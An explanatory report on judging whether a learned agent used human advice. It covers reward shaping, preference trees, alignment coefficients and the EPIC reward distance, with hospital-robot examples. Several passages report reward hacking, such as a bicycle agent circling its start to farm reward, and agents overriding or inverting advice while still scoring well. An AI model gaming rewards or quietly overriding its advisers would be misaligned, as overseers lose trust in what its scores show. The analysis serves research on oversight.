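# How to tell whether a learned agent is using human advice, and why task success does not show it

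## Human advice to learning agents, and four meanings of "using" it

Human advice to a learning agent is information from a person about how to act, which the agent may follow, follow in part or reject. For example, a teacher might tell a robot to turn left, or a programmer might leave a coding assistant notes on how to run a project's tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to the "Advice Taker", a program John McCarthy described in 1959 that could learn by being told, and to a framework from around 1980 that split the process into five steps. The last step is judging the value of the advice, so even this early framework allowed for an agent that considers advice and then does something else.

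People who give advice usually want to know afterwards whether the agent used it. But "used" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Agents, policies, rewards and returns

In this field, an agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. A learned agent is one that learned how to choose through training, instead of following handwritten rules as an ordinary program does.

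The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. For example, a robot following a policy might turn left at a given junction 70% of the time and right the other 30%.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, and whoever sets up the task decides what earns it. The return adds up the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, give the standard form, here written out:

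r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. Many of them also keep an estimate, called the value, of the expected return from each action.

These definitions don't mention advice. Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, so if the advised behaviour and the rewarded behaviour differ, training favours the rewarded one. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, writes that a teacher may see the agent first learn a policy that fits their instructions and later arrive at one that only maximises reward.

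### How advice gets in

Najar and Chetouani define advice as a teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task, which separates it from demonstration. They say it can enter the learning process through the reward, the value estimates, the policy, or the choice of a single action. When advice acts matters at least as much as where it enters for testing whether an agent used it. Some advice acts only during training, some only when the finished agent runs, and some at both times.

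Reward shaping adds a further reward, here derived from advice, to the reward the task itself gives. A person watches the robot and presses a button when it does well, and the program converts each press into a number. In a more elaborate version that Najar and Chetouani describe, the program learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the person would reward each action in each state. The agent then trains on

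R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a),

where R is the task's own reward and the weight β shrinks over time. All of this happens during training. Once training ends there is a policy and no separate piece of advice left to take away. To find out what the agent would have done without the advice, a tester has to train a second agent without it, and in practice several, since two training runs seldom end in exactly the same policy.

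Preferences between states can be used in a similar way. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, showed a person pairs of images of a simulated humanoid and asked which of the two was better. They built a ranking from the answers, turned it into a number F(s) for each state, and added that number to the task reward with a weight z(s) that the agent learned: R(s) + z(s) · F(s). Because the weight is learned, training can weaken or override the person's ranking. This advice also acts only during training, but a tester can examine the combined reward afterwards by checking which state in each of the person's pairs now scores higher.

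A suggested action takes effect more immediately. In Krening's system, when a person says "go right", the agent goes right at once, overriding its own choice, and keeps going for a set number of steps. It also stores the advice for that state and follows it whenever the state recurs, unless the person has since said something different. Meanwhile, the agent keeps learning from the rewards that the advised moves bring. The advice is therefore held both in the store, which still affects the agent's actions when it runs, and in the policy, which the advised experience has shaped. Wiping the store leaves the advice's effect on the policy in place. Najar and Chetouani describe lighter designs in which a suggestion only narrows or biases the agent's current choice, and any lasting effect comes from the agent experiencing what happens next.

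Advice can also be text in a language model's context, which is the text the model continues when it produces output, including commands to other programs. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, study files of notes that a coding agent receives with its task, some written by the project's developers and others by a model. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, insert advice halfway through a task, as a message after the actions and observations so far. Their adviser is also a language model, trained on whether the agent succeeded after receiving its advice. Human advisers don't get this training, so their advice should not be expected to produce gains as large as those reported, but it would enter the context in the same way.

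In both of these studies, the agent's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the advice is in effect. This makes testing far easier, because running the same agent on the same task without the text gives a no-advice baseline. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026), by contrast, trains an agent with a set of written tips from the beginning. One part of the agent picks the tip that best suits the current state, another part acts on that tip for a fixed number of steps, and the agent keeps consulting the tips after training. Without the tips, this agent would face a situation it never trained for, so it might do worse for that reason alone.

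### Influence, conformance, benefit and acknowledgement

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by a left or a right corridor of equal length. It earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each person it passes within a metre. A staff member advises it to "take the left corridor and slow down at the door." That evening, someone reports that the robot used the advice.

They may mean influence: the robot would have behaved differently had the advice been absent or different. A recording of the actual run cannot show whether this is true, because the claim is about a run that never took place. The influence also need not be what the adviser intended. Suppose that without advice the robot takes the left corridor at full speed, and that the word "door" makes it take the right one because the doors in its training were mostly shut. The advice changed the route, but the robot did neither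 of the things the staff member wanted, earned the same score as before and reported nothing about the advice.

Or they may mean conformance, which is a match between the advice and the agent's behaviour or learned preferences, whatever the cause. A robot that always goes left, and slows at every door because the manufacturer set a speed limit there, conforms fully to advice to go left and slow at the door, even if it never received that advice. Conformance can also be partial, as when the robot goes left but goes through the door at full speed.

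Benefit means that the task result is better with the advice than without it. It is the hardest of the four meanings to isolate, since a result ordinarily improves only because the agent acted differently. Advice can improve the result without influencing the agent, but only in contrived cases. Suppose the people waiting for parcels overhear the advice and go to stand in the left corridor. The robot takes the right corridor, moving exactly as it would have without the advice, but it now passes nobody and loses no points. Outside such cases, a properly measured benefit implies influence, but it doesn't imply conformance, because an agent can benefit from advice by doing something other than what the adviser proposed.

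Acknowledgement is the agent's statement that it used or rejected the advice. A robot with a language model can send the message "took the left corridor as advised" after taking the right one.

When people say "it used my advice", they mostly seem to mean that the agent did what the adviser said (conformance) because the adviser said so (influence). This meaning leaves out a case that many advisers would also accept as use. The robot might weigh the advice to go left, find the left corridor blocked, and go right, as it would have without the advice. From outside, this rejection looks the same as neglect, in which the robot never considered the advice.

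Real systems can also use advice in one of these four senses without using it in another. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents used uv, a tool that manages Python software packages, 1.6 times per task when the notes mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when they did not. The notes may not have caused that difference, because projects whose notes mention uv are likely to be the ones set up for it. But when the researchers removed the notes and ran the agents on the same tasks, the agents used such project-specific tools less, which points to influence as well as conformance. The evidence for benefit was weaker. Notes written by human developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average over 138 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21).

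In one of the humanoid cases that Verma and colleagues tested, the person preferred a standing posture while the task rewarded walking. The agent's score came close to the best achievable, but its combined reward ranked bent postures above straight ones, against the person's preference. Someone who saw only the score could easily have concluded that the advice had worked. Verma and colleagues use the term "advice-conformance problem" for the task of showing advisers how far an agent conforms to their advice.

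Whether advice benefits an agent also depends on the baseline. In Krening's game, an agent has to rescue an injured person near a radiation leak. When a simulated adviser gave it four directions, the agent took a path that kept clear of the radiation in every episode from the first, finishing in 12 steps with a reward of 100. A shorter path beside the radiation takes 10 steps and earns 102. The advised agent does clearly better than a beginner that still makes many mistakes, but it earns two points less than an agent that has already found the short path. A teacher who cares about radiation would presumably accept that loss.

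### Advice and instructions that define the task

All of this assumes that the task exists apart from the advice. Some language sent to an agent instead defines the task. "Bring the parcel to room 12" defines what counts as success, and without it there is nothing to score. "Take the left corridor" is advice, because the robot would still have a parcel to deliver without it.

Luketina and colleagues make this distinction for language in reinforcement learning. In the language-conditional setting, language is part of how the task is defined, as when the command "go to the red hat" sets the goal. In the language-assisted setting, the agent could solve the task without the language, which only helps it learn. Their example is a game manual which explains that a key opens doors of its own colour. Zhang and colleagues repeat the distinction in 2026. Luketina and colleagues add that the categories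 are not mutually exclusive, and a full sequence of instructions often falls between them because the agent may not need it to solve the underlying problem, but it gives the learning some structure.

The wording alone does not determine which kind a sentence is. If the hospital starts deducting points for speed at the door, "slow down at the door" becomes part of the task, and a good score is then some evidence that the robot slowed down. As long as the reward does not depend on speed, a good score is not evidence of that. The notes in Gloaguen's study are borderline. A developer may regard "use uv" as a project rule, but the tests that decided success checked only whether the finished code worked, so for scoring it was advice.

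The word "instruction" can mislead, because Najar and Chetouani use it for a kind of advice, the suggestion of a single action or a plan of actions. They stress that the robot is free not to follow it. In this report, such a suggestion counts as advice and does not define the task.

### Who needs to know

An adviser deciding whether to keep advising first needs to know whether the advice influences the agent, since there is little point in advising an agent that would act the same without it. Krening had 24 people without expertise in machine learning train two agents, one that obeyed spoken directions and one that learned from praise and criticism. They found the first less frustrating and clearer about how it used their input. Krening also reports that people were more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. Krening expects frustrated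 people to stop advising, though this is more a plausible expectation than a measured result. Verma and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which an adviser sees the agent succeed, credits the advice, and keeps giving advice that the agent has overridden.

A developer mostly wants to know about benefit and cost. In Gloaguen's tests, the developers' own notes raised the cost of running the agents by up to 19%, and notes written by a model raised it by 20% or more on average with no gain in success. Knowing about influence also helps the developer choose a fix. Advice that the agent follows without benefit needs better content, but advice that doesn't change the agent's behavior may not be reaching it at all.

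The score is often irrelevant to a safety reviewer, who wants the robot to slow down at the door even though the reward ignores speed. Whether it slows down is a question of conformance, but the reviewer also wants to know why it does. If the cause is the manufacturer's speed limit, a software update that removes the limit will end the slowing, and the advice will not restore it.

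## Why a good task score does not show that advice was used

The task score is often the only evidence an adviser has about whether an agent used the advice. It is weak evidence, because the agent can usually reach the same score without the advice. One common way of turning advice into reward provably doesn't change which policy is best.

### Four combinations

For now, let "used" mean influence. A run of the delivery robot can then end in four ways.

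| | Parcel delivered | Parcel not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Advice used | The robot goes left because of the advice and delivers | The robot goes left because of the advice and meets a locked door |
| Advice not used | The robot takes the route it would have taken anyway and delivers | The robot takes the route it would have taken anyway and gets stuck behind a trolley |

A success rate counts only the runs in the "delivered" column. If the robot delivers 80 parcels out of 100, the advice may have changed its behaviour in all 100 runs, in none of them, or in any number in between. A failed delivery isn't good evidence that the agent ignored the advice, since an agent can fail because it followed bad advice. Defining "used" as following the advice would move some runs from one row to the other, but the success rate still wouldn't show how many runs belong in each row.

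Success is evidence that the robot used the advice only to the extent that success would have been less likely without it. Suppose a staff member thinks the robot has a 50% chance of using the advice. If the robot delivers 90% of the time when it uses the advice and 85% of the time when it doesn't, one delivery raises the probability that it used the advice from 50% to about 51%. But if the advice is the code to a locked door, and a robot without the code gets through once in 10,000 tries, the same delivery makes it almost certain that the robot used the advice.

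Advice to a learning agent is more often like the first case. Training is supposed to find a good policy with or without advice, and the better it does this, the less the final score depends on the advice.

### Advice that cancels out

Suppose the robot now earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting, so the return is the sum of the rewards. Both corridors take six steps, so each has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. A staff member prefers the left corridor, and a programmer wants to add this preference to the training reward.

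The simplest way is a bonus of 5 for entering the left corridor. Left is then worth 9 during training and right is still worth 4, so a well-trained robot goes left. The programmer must give the bonus only once per run. Otherwise the robot could walk in and out of the corridor forever, gaining 5 and losing 2 on each round trip. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping (Klassen, 2016). They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

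Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The programmer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how good the advice considers that state to be. On each step from *s* to the next state *s′*, the agent receives the change in potential as an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

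Suppose the potential is 5 in the left corridor and 0 elsewhere, including at the goal. With γ = 1, the robot gains 5 when it enters the corridor, gains nothing extra while inside, and loses 5 when it steps out to the goal, so the extra rewards add up to zero. Turning back doesn't help either, because the robot loses the 5 as soon as it leaves the corridor.

The table gives the returns the robot trains on, including the added reward. Its last column is for a shorter right corridor, which comes up again below.

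| Added reward | Left, six steps | Right, six steps | Right, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Potential of 5 on the left | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Plain bonus of 1 on the left | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Plain bonus of 5 on the left | 9 | 4 | 6 |

The cancellation is not special to corridors. Let Q*(s, a) be the optimal action value, which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

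Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over the states that may come next and the maximum is over the next action *a′*. Following Klassen's version of the proof, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The middle part, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the shaping reward F, so Q* − Φ satisfies the equation that defines the optimal action value for an agent trained on R + F. In the discounted case only one function satisfies that equation, so the shaped value is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, subtracting it cannot change which action has the highest value, and the advice therefore leaves the best policy unchanged.

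Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, including poor ones. From a given starting state, shaping shifts all returns by the same amount and so preserves their order. This matters in practice because few trained agents are exactly optimal. He also notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which would make learning easy. Even that advice, which would contain nearly everything worth knowing about the task, would leave the best policy unchanged.

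The result depends on some conditions. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the theory, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that in tasks that end, the potential at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Programmers usually set it to zero. In the corridor, leaving out the final −5 turns the potential into a plain bonus and makes left worth 9. An adviser who has a change of mind may revise the potential during training, as long as each step uses the version in force on departure for *s* and the version in force on arrival for *s′*.

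Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by characterising all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour therefore can't tell which of the resulting rewards the agent trained on, or whether any of them contained advice.

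This argument applies only to advice that enters through the reward. Advice given as text in a language model's context does not cancel out in this way, so in that case only the argument from the four combinations shows why a good task score does not establish that the advice was used.

### Advice as a head start

If potential-based advice does not change the best policy, what does it do? *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) answers this for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took in that state part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

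Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives the shaping reward F and starts with some table of estimates. The other receives no shaping reward, but each of its starting estimates is higher by Φ(s). When the first learner updates an estimate, the error it corrects is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's error contains the same terms, because its estimate for the next state includes Φ(s′) and its estimate for the current state includes Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so the learners choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, such as picking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random exceptions, or picking actions with higher estimates more often. The advice therefore amounts to initial estimates that experience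 then corrects.

In the corridor example, estimates inside the left corridor therefore start at 5, while all others start at 0. Suppose the robot replaces its old estimate completely after each step. Its first step into the left corridor gives "go left" an estimate of −1 + 5 = 4, and its first step into the right corridor gives "go right" an estimate of −1. So early on, the robot favours the left corridor even if it has never reached the goal.

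If both corridors take six steps, the robot may stay with the left one, since the right one is no better. The advice has then permanently decided its route, but the score is 4 in either corridor. If the right corridor takes only four steps, a robot that explores enough will eventually discover the return of 6 and switch. But a robot that always takes the action with the highest current estimate can get stuck on the left with a return of 4. Ng and colleagues' theorem is about which policy is best, and a particular training run may not find that policy. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem also does not settle how fast the agent learns, and warns against extending Wiewiora's equivalence to neural networks without further argument.

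If a fair comparison shows that agents learn faster with the advice than without it, then the advice influenced training. But the finished agent may no longer behave differently because of it, and the content of the advice may not have caused the speedup. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search extremely long, while optimistic ones keep it manageable in environments without chance. So a programmer could presumably speed up learning by giving every state except the goal the same high potential, which contains no advice about corridors. Slower learning doesn't show that the agent ignored the advice either, since a badly chosen potential can slow an agent down only by influencing it.

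Some methods deliberately remove the advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which learns one set of estimates from the task reward and another from the expert's reward. The agent acts on the first set plus ξ times the second, and ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. After that, the agent chooses actions from the task estimates alone. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), PIES converges to the optimal policy whatever the quality of the advice, and good advice speeds it up. The same paper shows that an earlier method for turning any advice into potentials could change the best policy, though it was supposed to leave it unchanged, so a claimed guarantee is not enough to show that advice has left no trace.

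### Advice that the task outweighs

Plain bonuses don't cancel out, but a good score is no more informative about them. The four-step right corridor returns 6. A plain bonus of 1 raises the left corridor's return from 4 to 5, so a well-trained robot still goes right. The training reward included the advice, but the task reward outweighed it. The robot scores 6, the same as a robot trained without the bonus.

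With a bonus of 5, going left is worth 9 in training, so the robot goes left. Its task score, which excludes the bonus, is now 4. Someone who took a higher score as a sign of use would wrongly conclude that the other robot used the advice and this one did not.

In these examples the programmer fixed the size of the bonus. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) let the agent learn how much the advice should count. Their method, which Verma and colleagues later used for the humanoid, adds the advice to the task reward with a learned weight that can depend on both the state and the action. Training alternates between improving the policy on the combined reward, with the weights held fixed, and adjusting the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the task reward alone. This adjustment raises the weight on advice that helps and lowers it on advice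 that gets in the way.

Hu and colleagues tested three variants on a standard problem in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced for up to 200 steps. When the added reward favoured pushes that straightened the pole, its average weight rose from 1 to about 1.5 in one variant and 1.8 in another. They then reversed the advice, so the agent lost 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents that received this penalty unweighted performed poorly throughout training. With learned weights, two of the variants kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result for an agent with no added reward, and the third reached 130.

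The weights in those runs had become negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a reward. A weight of zero would have been enough merely to ignore the advice. New agents that started with the learned weights did better than the agent without added reward. They benefited from the advice by doing the opposite. An adviser who saw only the number of steps would have had no reason to suspect this.

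In another set of tests, the added reward favoured using little force at the joints of simulated robots. Earlier researchers had used this as a safety constraint, but Hu and colleagues say that here they cared only about the task reward. On a one-legged hopping robot, two variants scored far better than the other methods after first reducing the force and then increasing it again. If someone had asked for gentle movement, the robot would have scored well on the task while still moving forcefully.

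The experiments show that an agent can score well with positive, negative or changing weights on the added rewards. But the researchers wrote all these rewards as formulas, so the experiments do not show how well learned weights would cope with the gaps and inconsistencies in a person's live advice.

### Whether success is all an adviser should care about

One can accept all of this and still think it doesn't matter whether the agent used the advice. People give advice to help an agent do its task. If the agent does the task well, perhaps by a route the adviser hadn't thought of, it seems petty to complain that it didn't use the advice.

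This view has a lot in its favor. It is close to the aim of potential-based shaping, which uses advice to speed up learning without letting mistaken advice spoil the result. Testing practice for language-model agents also partly supports it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to evaluating coding agents, notes that on complex tasks a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct path, and recommends checking the outcome in such cases rather than requiring a fixed sequence of steps. Making an agent follow advice can also lower its task score, as when the robot with the bonus of 5 gives up two points to go left. And for a program that plays chess to win, it is hard to see what an adviser would want beyond better results.

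In a hospital, unlike in chess, staff may need to know how an agent will act as well as how well it scores. Verma and colleagues warn that someone who sees an agent succeed may form false expectations of its conduct. For example, the robot that scores 6 goes right after a staff member advised it to go left. A porter who assumes that it goes left might leave beds in the right corridor. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show the porter which route the robot takes. Collisions would show up in later scores, but only after the robot had run into a bed.

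The false credit that Verma and colleagues worry about can also lower scores. If the staff member concludes that "go left" was good advice, they may give it to a second robot that obeys every direction, and that robot will score 4 where it could have scored 6. So even an adviser who cares only about results needs to know whether the first robot's success came from the advice. Developers face a similar problem when they test other changes to an agent. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an apparent improvement in score that had little to do with the agent's ability, and much of it disappeared once an engineer fixed a defect in the testing setup.

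The outcome view is weakest when the task reward leaves something out. Suppose patients are sleeping beside the right-hand corridor, so the staff member said "go left." The reward doesn't count noise, so the robot goes right and scores 6. If the reward subtracted 3 points for waking patients, going right would score 3 and going left would score 4. The staff member was correct about what the hospital wanted, and the robot overrode the advice because the reward was wrong.

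The hospital should fix the reward, and the score would then be a much better guide. But someone first has to notice that the reward needs fixing, and overridden advice is one of the few signs of this that an adviser could act on. If everyone looks only at the score, they will see a 6 and leave the reward as it is.

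## Comparing what the agent has learned to prefer with what the adviser preferred

When advice enters through the reward function, someone can check after training whether that function ranks situations the way the adviser did. Verma and colleagues proposed this check in 2022. They argue that an agent should let its adviser see whether training used the advice as intended and, where possible, which parts it rejected.

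To say that an agent prefers one state to another means here only that its training reward gives the first state a higher number.

### Building a preference tree

The method begins with a knockout tournament between states sampled from the task, which the adviser sees as images. The adviser picks the better image in each pair, and the winners go on to the next round until one state is left. The first-round pairs are random, because a carefully chosen draw could let a particular state win.

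For example, the humanoid might have a straight posture in images s₁ and s₃ and a bent one in s₂ and s₄. An adviser who wants a straight posture would pick s₁ over s₂, s₃ over s₄, and then s₁ over s₃.

The program condenses the tournament into a tree in which each state appears only once. Here s₁ is at the top, the two states it beat (s₂ and s₃) are directly below it, and s₄ is below s₃. Each link's weight is the difference in height between its two states in the tournament. A winner appears at several heights, and the paper doesn't specify which one to use. Using the highest gives heights of 2 for s₁, 1 for s₃, and 0 for s₂ and s₄. The link from s₁ to s₂ then has weight 2, and the other two links have weight 1.

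The program turns the tree into rewards from the bottom up. A state with nothing below it gets −r_b. Any other state *s* gets an average over the states *c* directly below it:

T(s) = average of [ T(c) + r_e · w(s, c) ],

where w(s, c) is the weight of the link, and r_b and r_e are positive constants. With both constants set to 1, s₂ and s₄ get −1, and s₃ gets −1 + 1 = 0. The top state s₁ gets the average of −1 + 2 and 0 + 1, which is 1.

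The averaging turns out to make no difference. If heights work as above, every state below *s* contributes the same amount, and the formula reduces to

T(s) = r_e · height(s) − r_b.

A state's reward depends only on how many rounds it won, so the draw affects it. Suppose the draw had paired s₁ with s₃ and s₂ with s₄. The same adviser would pick s₁ over s₃, perhaps s₂ over s₄, and then s₁ over s₂. The bent posture s₂ would then get 0 and the straight posture s₃ would get −1, although this adviser prefers any straight posture to any bent one. One in three random draws of these four states pairs the two straight postures in the first round, so the rewards can contradict the adviser's preferences before the agent has learned anything from them.

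For states that the adviser never saw, Verma and colleagues calculate an advice reward F(s) from how similar those states are to states in the tree. They also multiply by depth in the tree, but don't specify where depth starts. If the top has depth 0, the adviser's favourite state contributes nothing. The example below skips this calculation and uses the tree values as F.

### Building the agent's tree

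The program then reruns the tournament from the same first-round pairs. This time the winner of each pair is the state with the higher combined reward, R(s) + z(s) · F(s), where *z* is the learned weight on the advice. The result is the agent's preference tree, which the adviser can compare with their own.

Suppose the task reward favours the two bent postures, and the weight is the same in every state.

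| State | Posture | Task reward | Advice reward | Combined, weight 1 | Combined, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | straight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| s₂ | bent | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| s₃ | straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₄ | bent | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

With a weight of 4, every match ends as the adviser decided, and the two trees are identical. With a weight of 1, s₂ beats s₁, s₄ beats s₃, and s₂ beats s₄ in the final. The agent's tree has a bent posture at the top, so the adviser can see that something has gone wrong.

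The trees don't show everything, because once a first-round result changes, the two tournaments compare different pairs. The adviser never judged s₂ against s₄. The adviser's final, s₁ against s₃, doesn't take place in the agent's tournament, although the combined reward ranks that pair the same way the adviser did.

### The humanoid experiment

Verma and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of advice to the simulated humanoid, whose task reward favours walking. For good advice, they set the advice reward equal to the task reward. The learned weight was nearly constant across states, and the agent's tree matched the adviser's. The bad advice came from a person who preferred a standing position and chose between images. This is the case described earlier, in which the agent achieved a near-best score while ranking bent postures above straight ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the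 agent had to reject the advice.

They then showed the two trees from the bad-advice case to 20 people, all of whom recognised that the trees conveyed different preferences. When told that the first tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether they believed the second favoured a bent one, 85% said yes. This is encouraging, but agreeing with a suggested description is easier than working out the difference unprompted. The paper also doesn't mention showing anyone two trees that agreed, so it is unclear how often people would see a conflict where there was none.

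### What a match or a mismatch can show

The good-advice case is a weak test of whether the agent used the advice. If F equals R and the weight z is constant, the combined reward is (1 + z) · R, which ranks states as the task reward does for any weight above −1. That includes a weight of 0, at which the agent ignores the advice. The trees would therefore have matched even if the advice had no influence, so the match shows only conformance.

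A mismatch is more informative, because it shows that the combined reward conflicts with at least some of the adviser's choices. But advice described as "rejected" may have been ignored, outweighed or inverted. In the table, the task reward alone gives the same tree as the combined reward with a weight of 1, although the advice does nothing in the first case and halves the lead of s₂ over s₁ in the second. A negative weight, like the ones Hu and colleagues found when they reversed the advice, could also produce this tree. The learned weights would help to separate these possibilities, but Verma and colleagues don't report them for the bad-advice case.

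A third tournament, run on the task reward alone, would also help. If its tree differed from the agent's, the advice must have changed the ranking. If the trees were the same, the advice might still have changed the size of the rewards, as it does here with a weight of 1.

It is also somewhat unclear what the humanoid's reward favours. A still image shows posture but not speed, and a reward for walking presumably depends on speed. The bent postures may have ranked higher because the humanoid happened to be moving in those images.

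Verma and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop as initial results from one environment and one learning method. They planned to test other environments, kinds of advice and methods, and to show advisers more varied states. A limited search found no such follow-up. The comparison also gives no numerical score, so two advisers could look at the same pair of trees and disagree about how serious the difference is.

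### A score for agreement

Later work on designing rewards offers a suitable score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's choices with those a reward function implies for the same pairs. The pairs consist of trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions, and the reward function "chooses" the trajectory with the higher return. The coefficient is

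(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement.

The same arithmetic works for single states. With a weight of 0, the combined reward in the table disagrees with two of the adviser's three choices and ties on the third, so the coefficient is −2/√6, or about −0.82. With a weight of 1, it agrees with one choice and disagrees with two, which gives (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. With a weight of 4, the coefficient is 1. The preference trees were identical for weights of 0 and 1, but the coefficient shows the difference that the advice made.

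Some evidence suggests that people find the coefficient useful. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to adjust the eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon landing until it fitted an expert's preferences. All 11 could see the returns their reward gave to each pair of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six touched down on the landing pad in 63% of runs on average, against 20% for the other five. The estimates are very rough because the groups were so small, and the expert was one of the researchers. The practitioners were also designing a reward, not checking whether a finished agent had taken someone's advice.

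*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to measure how well learned rewards agree with a task's own reward. On a task where a humanoid had to stand, five learning methods scored between −0.01 and 0.63. A learned reward can therefore rank trajectories in an order almost unrelated to the intended one.

The coefficient also depends on which pairs the adviser judged, and it counts every pair equally. If a hospital robot's reward agrees with staff on nine of ten pairs, the coefficient is 0.8, even if the tenth pair is the only one about sleeping patients.

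### Distances that disregard shaping

Comparing rewards state by state or step by step can mislead when the rewards include potential-based shaping. In the earlier corridor example, the first step to the left looked far better than the first step to the right, although the complete runs had equal returns. Comparing whole trajectories largely avoids the problem. Muslimani and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that, in tasks that never end, shaping does not change the order of trajectories if they have the same distribution of starting states.

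Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, take a different approach and remove the shaping before comparing two reward functions. Their measure, EPIC, first converts each reward R into

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where the capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. To see why this works, add a shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and let *m* be the average potential of a randomly drawn state. The four terms change by

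- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),
- γ²m − γΦ(s′),
- Φ(s) − γm,
- γm − γ²m.

These add up to zero, so the shaping does not affect C. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions (steps from one state to the next) and calculates the distance as √(1 − ρ)/√2. The distance is 0 when the rewards differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

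Gleave and colleagues illustrate why comparing preferences can reveal more than watching a trained agent. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least. In a small grid, they also compared two rewards that have the same best policy when every move works as intended. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, because the best policies differ once the agent can slip off course.

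EPIC requires two numerical reward functions, and an adviser who only picked between images hasn't supplied one. A programmer could use F as the reference, but F is derived from the advice and contains any mistakes the tournament draw introduced. Muslimani's coefficient avoids this problem because it uses the adviser's choices directly.

The choice of which transitions to sample can also make the distance misleading. Gleave and colleagues built a deceptive reward for a maze that was correct everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. With transitions from random movement, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences that a program supplied in place of people. But agents trained on the deceptive reward had an average return of −30.4, while those trained on the preference-based reward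 had −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. When the sample mixed random movement with an expert's, the distance of the deceptive reward rose to 0.40.

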